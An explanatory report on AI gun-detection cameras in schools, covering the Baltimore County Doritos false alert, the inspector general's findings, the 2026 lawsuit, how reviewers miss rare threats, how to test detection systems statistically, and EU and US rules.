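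The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police, according to The Baltimore Banner. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. Baltimore County Public Schools says other staff receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", so under its procedure the cancellation should have ended the response.

The principal was one of those other staff and, at 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School officials say the principal didn't know that the safety office had cleared it. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. By then the call had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". It omitted that software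 had found an object that looked like a gun and that three people had decided it wasn't one.

The fullest account of what happened next is in the lawsuit. According to the complaint, as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. The complaint also alleges that the officers hadn't seen the cancellation, and that one remarked, "It's the Omnilert." No court has ruled on these allegations. Allen's own description of the stop, in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, also includes the drawn guns and the handcuffs.

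### What did the inspector general find?

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints, and reported in November 2025.

The office concluded that the bag alone hadn't triggered the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and its report described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, held at an angle near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the object's reflectiveness contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson had earlier blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. This account of the error is plausible, but the alert was still false. The account is also hard to confirm from one image, because a detector returns a box and a score without a reason. Investigators could test it by editing the image, for example by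 dulling the reflection, and running the detector again.

The office also found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. The office's reasoning doesn't quite settle the question, because a detector that never receives a person's race as an input could still make more errors on dark skin in poor light, where a hand and the object in it may have less contrast. Only comparing false alerts across groups would show whether it does. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which is a question about the principal's judgment that can't be resolved by testing the software.

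The findings on alert design are more useful to other sites. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The office found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could miss the cancellation notice. The principal reported noticing it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff, and hearing from police that officers had cleared the grounds.

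The district said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it gave investigators no attendance logs, so they couldn't verify this. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had trained nobody individually.

The office found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, WMAR reports. It recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that month.

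According to GovTech, the superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. These accounts fairly describe the first two minutes. But by design, the system also sent a picture of a supposed gunman to people who had no role in judging it, and showed it to them in a way that could hide the correction.

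### The November 2026 lawsuit

The students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, the case page published by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The students allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using this or similar software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

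*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, since the district had a protocol and its staff used it to cancel this alert. The inspector general's findings support the narrower claim that the protocol did too little to stop a cancelled alert from reaching the police.

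### What did review achieve in Baltimore County?

The inspector general's report contains some of the few published figures on what human review removes. Omnilert's monitoring service, which costs the district $560,000 a year, filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Applied to 10,000 objects flagged by the software, those rates give:

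| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 10,000 |
| Removed by Omnilert's monitoring | 9,600 |
| Forwarded to the district | 400 |
| Requiring police notification | fewer than 4 |

Without review, the police would have received more than 2,500 reports for each one they needed. No threshold or sensor change described so far cuts false alerts by close to that factor without missing many more guns. Review may miss guns too, but we can't tell from these figures.

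According to Matthews, the lawsuit cites the inspector general's report for its claim that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. The report doesn't establish that, or show that the detector is wrong 99% of the time, because an alert that doesn't require police may still be correct. Some of the alerts involved replica weapons, and others involved objects that deserved a closer look. A guard who recognises a drama student's prop has no reason to call the police, but the software was right that it looked like a gun.

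The figure also covers only the few cases that led to an alert. Because guns are so rare, most alerts can be false even when the detector seldom errs. Suppose the district received 5,000 alerts in two years, which would mean 125,000 flagged objects, or about 171 a day. If the software checked one frame a second on each of the district's 9,500 cameras, it would flag something in roughly one frame in 4.8 million. (The district has received thousands of alerts, but the 5,000 and the frame rate are assumptions.)

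The larger gap is that the figures don't include how many of the 9,600 discarded objects were real guns. Auditing a random sample wouldn't help much. Finding no guns in 299 discarded images would show, with 95% confidence, only that guns made up no more than about 1% of the discards, which could still mean 96 guns. Measuring how often reviewers discard real guns requires testing them on images known to contain guns.

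### Why do people miss rare threats?

Psychologists have measured this kind of miss for two decades, mostly with simulated baggage, medical images and simple shapes. In the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching artificial X-ray images of bags missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Other laboratory studies of untrained people have found miss rates of 40% or more when 10% or fewer of the images contain a target, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't remove the effect, since radiologists and US airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

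The main cause is a change in what people are willing to call a threat. Researchers separate this from the ability to see the threat by using two measures. If $H$ is the share of targets a person reports, $F$ is the share of harmless images the person wrongly reports, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

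Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well a person tells targets from harmless images. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. Suppose someone reports 93% of targets and wrongly reports 5% of harmless images. If their detection rate falls to 70% while $d'$ stays at 3.1, their rate of wrong reports must fall from 5% to about 0.5%, and $c$ must rise from 0.1 to 1.0. They still tell targets from harmless images equally well, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as a consistent finding across the research.

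People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers then look directly at fewer objects. This matters a great deal to someone searching a cluttered X-ray image, but it should matter less to someone reviewing a gun alert, because the software has already marked where to look.

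Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues compare two sets of experiments, published in 2007 and 2009, that used very similar methods. People missed more rare targets in the 2007 set, where they were told after every image whether they were right. In a later study of road hazards, the effect appeared only when people received feedback, and a study of blood-cell images found the same for both novices and experts. This is probably because, when targets are rare, almost all feedback confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers of gun alerts get similar feedback when a school tells them that a reported gun was something harmless, such as an umbrella.

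Guns are far rarer in this work than targets are in laboratory experiments. Experiments seldom use target rates below 1%, because a person would have to view thousands of images to see a few targets. In Baltimore County, fewer than 0.04% of flagged objects required police. A 30% miss rate from the laboratory can't be applied directly to that setting, but there is little reason to expect reviewers there to do better than the volunteers.

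### False alarms and machine suggestions

Repeated false alarms also affect whether people respond at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which in the 25% group meant ignoring most of them. This is a poor strategy if a missed threat does much more harm than a wasted check. The students were not security staff, and an employee whose only job is to open alerts will probably open them. The risk is greater for a principal or a guard who gets alerts in the middle of other work.

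A machine's suggestion can also lead people to the wrong answer. The clearest test with AI comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, giving them a suggested grade for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct 46% of the time and the inexperienced ones 20%.

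When reviewers check a gun alert, a box around the object and a score of 90% encourage them to see a gun, while a long run of false alerts encourages them to see a harmless object, such as an umbrella. Omnilert's staff allegedly decided to forward the Kenwood image, and they may have trusted the software too much. They could equally have been following a sensible policy of sending doubtful images to the customer, who can cancel a false alert but can't respond to a real one that the company discarded.

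### Is a second look at the same image a second opinion?

A reviewer can use knowledge that the detector lacks, such as what a bag of crisps looks like in someone's hand or when football practice ends. But a reviewer who sees only the detector's image can't recover details that the camera failed to record. If a phone and a pistol would appear as the same six dark pixels, any reviewer has to guess which one is in the image.

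For this reason, adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Suppose 80 of every 100 false alerts come from clear images, which a reviewer correctly dismisses 95% of the time, and 20 come from poor ones, which the reviewer dismisses half the time. One reviewer would leave 14 false alerts. A second would reduce that to about five, nearly all from poor images, because both reviewers often misjudge those. If the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, only about two would remain. If the second reviewer always made the same judgement as the first on poor images, about ten would remain.

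Kenwood shows that a second review can be useful. If the complaint is right, the district's staff stopped a false alert that Omnilert's staff had let through. The district's reviewers knew the school, and they may have seen more than a single frame, since Omnilert's alerts can include video as well as enlarged images. However, the principal also looked at the alert and still passed it on.

New information helps reviewers more than another opinion does. A live view from the same camera shows what the person does next, and a second camera shows the object from another side. At Kenwood, the boys were in front of the school for 13 minutes between the alert and the principal's call, and a few seconds of live video might have shown one of them eating from the bag. Checking takes time, however, and a gunman can do all the harm in seconds, as at Antioch. A school can reduce the risk from this delay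 by locking its doors as soon as an alert arrives, which does little harm if the alert is false, and then checking the live video before it calls for armed officers.

### Can inserted test threats keep reviewers alert?

Airport X-ray software can insert the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the operator notices. A gun-alert service could test its reviewers the same way by adding pictures of staged guns to their queue.

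The evidence that inserting test images makes people more vigilant is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in another experiment that inserting test images was no better at preventing misses than having two people screen each case.

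Adding a few test guns may not help much. If one flagged object in 10,000 is a real gun, adding 100 test guns for every 10,000 objects raises the share of guns to about 1%, the level at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets. Raising it to 10% would take about 1,100 test guns, and people still miss many targets at that level.

Tests are much more valuable as a way to measure how often reviewers discard real guns. If reviewers see 100 staged guns over several months and discard eight, the site can estimate this error rate at about 8%, a figure missing from the Baltimore County data. The test images have to be as dark and distant as the site's real ones, or the estimate will be too low. Telling reviewers about the guns they missed may also keep a long run of false alerts from convincing them that every alert is false. In one mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe,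 feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many cancers instead of too few. Each test image also needs a marker that keeps it in the review software, because a staged gun that reached a principal's phone could repeat the events at Kenwood.

### Who should be able to call the police?

Baltimore County already had one office with the authority to escalate an alert, but other people received the same image at the same time. The simplest fix is to send the image only to the people who have to judge it, and to notify everyone else after they confirm the alert. The inspector general's recommendation to reconsider the number of recipients is consistent with this change.

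Concentrating authority creates a different risk, since an alert sent to two people at 7 p.m. may go unanswered if both are driving home. The site needs a deputy, and a time limit after which an unanswered alert goes to someone else. The rule should apply only to people whose sole evidence is the alert, so that a teacher who sees a gun can still dial 911.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. At Kenwood, this would have forced the principal and the safety office to talk, which would probably have prevented the mistake. The rule needs an exception for new evidence, such as a second alert or a witness.

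### Making a cancellation reach everyone

A cancellation sent as a separate message works only if each recipient reads it in time. A better design changes the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the link sees "cancelled" across the picture and can't zoom past it. Using the app, as the inspector general advised, would at least show everyone the alert in the same format.

The app can't correct a copy of an alert, though. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot, which would still show a possible gun after the alert was cancelled. Updating the alert also couldn't change what the resource officer had already told the precinct in a call. The county police had taken part in the cancellation, and ten of their staff were on the original list of recipients, so the department already had information about the cancellation when the patrol cars set out.

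That makes the dispatcher the best person to make a final check. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations go automatically into the dispatch system and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone. A dispatcher who had looked up the Kenwood alert at 7:18 would have found that reviewers had cancelled it 12 minutes earlier. The check takes seconds, and it works however the report arrives, as long as the caller says the software generated it. The committee also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Officers who know that nobody has seen a gun in person have a reason to check for one before drawing their weapons.

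### Does it help to limit the number of alerts?

Fewer alerts give reviewers more time for each one. At 20 seconds per image, one person can check 180 an hour, so a busy afternoon that produces 400 an hour would leave them rushing or falling behind. A site should therefore staff for its busiest hour rather than the average one.

A fixed cap is a bad way to reduce the number of alerts, because the software would have to drop any beyond the limit, and one of them might be real. Raising the alert threshold also makes the software miss guns. It is safer to find out which cameras produce the most false alerts and fix the causes, such as a reflection or a badly placed lamp. Even after a large reduction, guns would still be rare among the alerts. Halving the harmless alerts in Baltimore County would at most double the share of flagged objects that need police, from under 0.04% to under 0.08%.

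## How can a buyer or regulator tell whether a system is reliable?

The best evidence comes from staging threats at the site and counting how many lead to an alert that someone can act on in time, then counting false alerts over weeks of normal operation. Vendors often advertise a single accuracy figure instead, like the 95% that CurvePoint promised schools, but two very different systems can have the same figure.

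### What a single accuracy figure hides

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. With a base rate $p$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$, it is

$$pd + (1-p)(1-f)$$

Suppose a vendor tests two scanners on 100 armed and 100 unarmed volunteers. One scanner detects 90 of the guns and raises no false alerts. The other detects all 100 guns but also alerts on ten unarmed people. Each is right about 190 of the 200 volunteers, so both are 95% accurate. At a school where 1,000 unarmed students arrive each morning, the first scanner would raise hardly any false alerts and the second about 100.

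When threats are rare, misses barely affect accuracy. If one person in 100,000 is armed, cutting the detection rate from 95% to zero would lower accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A buyer therefore needs separate miss and false alarm rates, along with the threshold and software version that produced them.

### A test plan for the whole system

Each trial should run from the moment a dummy gun comes into view until a usable alert reaches the person who has to act on it. A gun that the detector finds but a reviewer discards counts as a miss, as does an alert that arrives after an agreed time limit. The success rates at each stage multiply. If the cameras get a usable view of 90% of guns, the detector finds 95% of those, reviewers forward 92% of its findings and 97% of the forwarded alerts arrive in time, the whole system catches 76%, although the vendor could truthfully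 advertise a detector that finds 95%.

The site should fix the threshold, time limit and pass mark before the first trial, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. It should then vary the distance, the light and how much of the gun is hidden, and report each combination separately. The invented results below are for one school. The last column gives the highest true miss rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

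| Condition | Trials | Misses | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, daylight, gun in full view | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 20 m, daylight, gun in full view | 60 | 6 | 19% |
| 20 m, dusk, gun in full view | 60 | 21 | 46% |
| 20 m, dusk, gun half hidden | 60 | 39 | 75% |

The overall detection rate of 72.5% does not represent any of the rows well. A vendor that ran four-fifths of its trials at 5 metres in daylight could report about 93% with the same equipment. A district with several schools also needs results from each type of building, because camera height, lighting and width of view differ between them.

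Some trials should use a phone, an umbrella or a drill, carried the same way as the dummy gun. Otherwise a system that alerts on anything in an outstretched hand would get a perfect score.

The site can measure false alerts during ordinary operation, and should count them for each camera. Suppose 40 cameras raise 84 false alerts in two weeks, which is six a day for the school, or 0.15 per camera per day. If one camera facing a glass door caused 56 of them, it raises four a day, while the others average one every 20 days. Moving that camera would remove two-thirds of the false alerts without changing the threshold. The site should also report how many false alerts remain after review and how many reach the police, since those do the most harm.

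### How many trials are enough?

A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system misses no guns in 30 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the site needs 299 trials without a miss, and each miss raises the number required.

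| Misses in the test | Trials to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A strict test can also fail a good system. A system that misses 0.5% of guns has a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. A vendor could reasonably ask for a longer test that allows a few misses, provided both sides agree on the number allowed in advance.

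The more conditions a site tests, the more likely a system is to get a perfect score in at least one of them by luck. Suppose a site tests 12 combinations of distance, light and cover, with 30 trials each, and the system's true miss rate for guns is 10% in every combination. The chance of at least one perfect score is about 40%. The site should therefore publish all 12 results and repeat the trials for any condition it plans to rely on.

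Trials on this scale are affordable. At five minutes each, 300 trials take 25 hours. One Maryland district reported that a full-time employee costs $82,000 a year, so two employees would cost about $2,000 for that time.

### Why don't video frames count as separate trials?

Video frames from a single walk past a camera are so alike that together they count as little more than one trial. If a person carrying a gun takes 12 seconds to pass a camera recording 25 frames a second, the walk produces 300 frames, and ten walks produce 3,000. If the detector finds the gun in all 3,000, the formula gives a miss rate below 0.1% when each frame is counted as a trial. But the test contains only about ten trials, so the miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

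Separate walks can also be too similar. If one actor carries the same black pistol past the same camera 300 times in an afternoon, the test measures performance on that combination precisely but shows little about how the system would handle a silver revolver at night. The site should spread its trials across people, clothes, guns, cameras and days. When it can't, it should count groups of similar trials instead of individual trials. In Shrestha and colleagues' test of a vehicle decal, counting poses instead of photographs more than doubled the highest success rate consistent with the result.

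### Five kinds of test

Benchmark tests run detectors on a fixed set of labelled images. They are inexpensive, repeatable and good for comparing models, especially when the images include poor conditions. In *OD-VIRAT*, for instance, corrupting the surveillance frames changed which detectors scored best. But benchmarks don't test the site's own cameras and staff, and their scores can be too high if frames from one video appear in both the training and the test images. A good benchmark uses test images from videos, and preferably sites, that were not used in training.

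In a staged trial, the testers know where every gun or intruder is, so they can measure detection under known conditions at a real site. Sandia's DMA perimeter system detected every test intruder in the desert but fell short in parts of the Waterford nuclear plant, so a buyer can't assume that one site's result will hold at another. Staff also tend to pay more attention when they know a trial is under way.

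Covert tests show how a system performs when staff don't know they are being tested. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned weapons or mock explosives through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Three detections in 70 are consistent with a true detection rate of about 1% to 12%. The tests predate today's AI detectors, and they covered machines, searches and staff together, so the total doesn't show which of these failed. The testers also knew how checkpoints worked, so checkpoints might have been much more likely to catch an ordinary passenger who had forgotten they were carrying a pistol.

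Covert tests with a realistic gun are too dangerous for a school, where an officer could shoot the actor. Testers can more safely film the trials when the building is empty and play the footage into the system on an ordinary day. Reviewers then see the footage among the real alerts, while the dispatch centre knows which alerts are tests.

Adversarial testing gives specialists time and information to find the system's weak points. Unlike the other tests, it measures how the system performs in the worst case the testers can find, which they then repeat. All eight Marines in the DARPA test reached the robot undetected, which puts the detection rate for tricks like theirs below about 31% with 95% confidence. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that this team didn't find one in the time it had, so the test report should include how long the testers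 worked, what they knew about the detector and whether they could practise on it. Testers also need to tailor their attacks to any defence the system uses, because defences that stop standard patches often fail against adaptive attacks.

Monitoring after installation covers far more hours than any trial. It can reveal broken cameras, seasonal changes and a rise in false alerts, but not most misses. *What Happens When School Districts Get Serious About Weapons Detection*, a blog post by the scanner company Xtract One, describes weapon detection systems that Houston's school district had installed at every high school by January 2025. The district's police chief reported that the systems had found no weapons and had "worked as they should". As with the New York subway pilot, this could mean that there were no weapons to find or that the scanners missed them.

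The number of weapons a system finds doesn't show how many it missed. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. That count would be the same whether six firearms were present or 60.

A short repeat test after every software update fills part of this gap. Thirty trials can't prove that a miss rate is low, but they will usually expose a bad update. If an update raised the miss rate to 30%, the chance of seeing three or fewer misses in 30 trials would be less than 1%.

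### Maryland's study of school weapon detection

Maryland has spent two years studying weapon detection in its schools, mainly by collecting information. The law behind the study, the Maryland General Assembly's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), covers metal detectors, cameras and AI software. It required the state's Center for School Safety to request any available assessments of each technology's effectiveness and bias, but not to test the technology itself. Two vendors, ZeroEyes and Volt.AI, testified in favour of the bill.

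The Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) published an interim report under the same title on 1 December 2025, after surveying and meeting with all 24 of the state's school districts. Most of the costs in the table are averages of what a few districts reported.

| System | Districts using it | Districts considering it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld metal detector | 14 | 2 | $210 each |
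| Walk-through detector | 6 | 6 | $17,500 each |
| Walk-through detector with AI | 3 | 0 | $100,000 each |
| Camera software with AI | 4 | 6 | $3,000 per school, plus $100–300 per camera a year |
| Gunshot detector | 1 | 1 | $1,100 each |

Fifteen districts used only handheld detectors, mainly because of the cost of equipment and staff. A walk-through lane needs at least two people, and districts said three or four per entrance would be ideal. Two districts with AI walk-through detectors reported frequent repairs, and one took spare parts from broken units. Operators' initial training lasted between an hour and a day, which is short for a job that includes searching students.

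The interim report contains much less information about reliability. The Maryland Center for School Safety warns that no system identifies weapons with 100% accuracy and that a person must check every alert. It describes false alerts as "not uncommon" but gives no false-alert or detection rates. Seven districts said their schools had become safer, and some cited fewer weapons. But the centre found no definitive research showing that these systems reduce incidents, and the districts' impressions can't show whether the systems deterred people from bringing weapons or failed to detect them.

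The final report was due on 1 December 2026. The centre planned to include technical information on widely available systems and to gather formal evaluations of them. Those evaluations will help buyers only if they report the number of trials and the test conditions. Otherwise, a state report that repeats vendors' accuracy figures would have the same gaps as the advertisements.

Individual districts have also run pilots, but these have produced less evidence. Hempfield's superintendent said publicly that Wi-AI was nowhere near 95% accurate, which was useful to other districts even without an exact figure. Ramirez (2026) reported in August, in *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract*, that the superintendent in Montgomery County, Maryland, had quietly signed a contract to test AI weapons screening in high schools. A pilot could supply the figures that Maryland's interim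 report lacks, but only if the district sets the test conditions beforehand and publishes the results.

### What do the rules require?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to report accuracy, but that duty doesn't apply yet. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The systems must also perform consistently throughout their lives and resist faults and attacks. The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum detection rate. The European Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy.

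Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were missing. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so until the rest are published, there is no agreed test for "appropriate" accuracy.

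The Act also treats the main types of security system differently:

- Face watch lists are a form of remote biometric identification, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists as high-risk where the law permits it at all.
- Perimeter systems might count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre as an example, which is close but not the same.
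- Gun detection on school cameras has no entry of its own in Annex III. It might still qualify if a site used it to dispatch police, because the annex covers AI for dispatching emergency services.
- Airport scanners fall under aviation security law, which Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, shows in Section B of Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text, under which Article 15 doesn't apply directly to products in that section. Officials must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for approving aviation security equipment.

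The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. A European school buying gun detection shouldn't wait for a ruling on whether Article 15 applies, since it can write the same duty to declare accuracy into its contract.

In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI is voluntary guidance with no pass mark. It sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The main types for detectors are evasion, which fools a trained model; poisoning, which corrupts its training; and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its data. Article 15 addresses similar attacks, and a buyer can use the taxonomy as a checklist for a security test. For example, a vendor that has tried only printed patches has tested for evasion but not poisoning.

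Poisoning is a realistic concern for systems that learn from their own alerts. If reviewers wrongly cancel alerts for a certain small pistol and the vendor trains the system on those images as harmless examples, the next version may miss that pistol more often. An attacker could try to cause the same error deliberately. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit such feedback loops. For a gun detector, the provider could check a sample of cancelled alerts before training on them.

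### Should vendors publish their test results?

Vendors have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A report that a detector misses small silver pistols beyond 12 metres, or that one cafeteria camera can't see behind a pillar, would help someone planning an attack. Exact thresholds and model details could also help an attacker design adversarial clothing. Publishing a low detection rate may weaken deterrence, even if it doesn't show how to evade the detector. Competitors could quote a poor result long after an update had fixed the problem.

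Maryland's law partly reflects this argument. Information the state collects from school districts is not a public record, and the centre must report "in a manner that does not jeopardize school safety". The centre's interim report therefore names no schools, and it also does not name products or vendors.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for overall results. If a system is known to miss one gun in five, a school may decide to spend the money on door locks or staff instead, while an attacker still doesn't know which guns it misses. Secrecy also makes it easy to publish only favourable results, as when Evolv withheld the longer report on its stadium test and released a shorter one. Attackers may also discover weak points without any report, as the Marines did when they used a cardboard box to avoid detection.

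It would be reasonable to publish the detection rate, the number of false alerts per camera per day, the number of trials, the broad test conditions and the tester's name. The buyer's security staff and the regulator would receive the full results, including the blind spots, in confidence. Article 15 alone would not ensure publication, because instructions for use go to the organisation running the system and not necessarily to the public.

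Keeping test data secret can improve a test if an independent laboratory controls the data. NIST evaluates face-recognition software on images it withholds from developers, so they can't tune their products to the test. It then publishes the results by name. A state could do the same for gun detection by filming staged trials at several schools, keeping the footage private and running each vendor's software on it. Districts would still need to test their own cameras and reviewers, but they could start with products that had passed the state's test.
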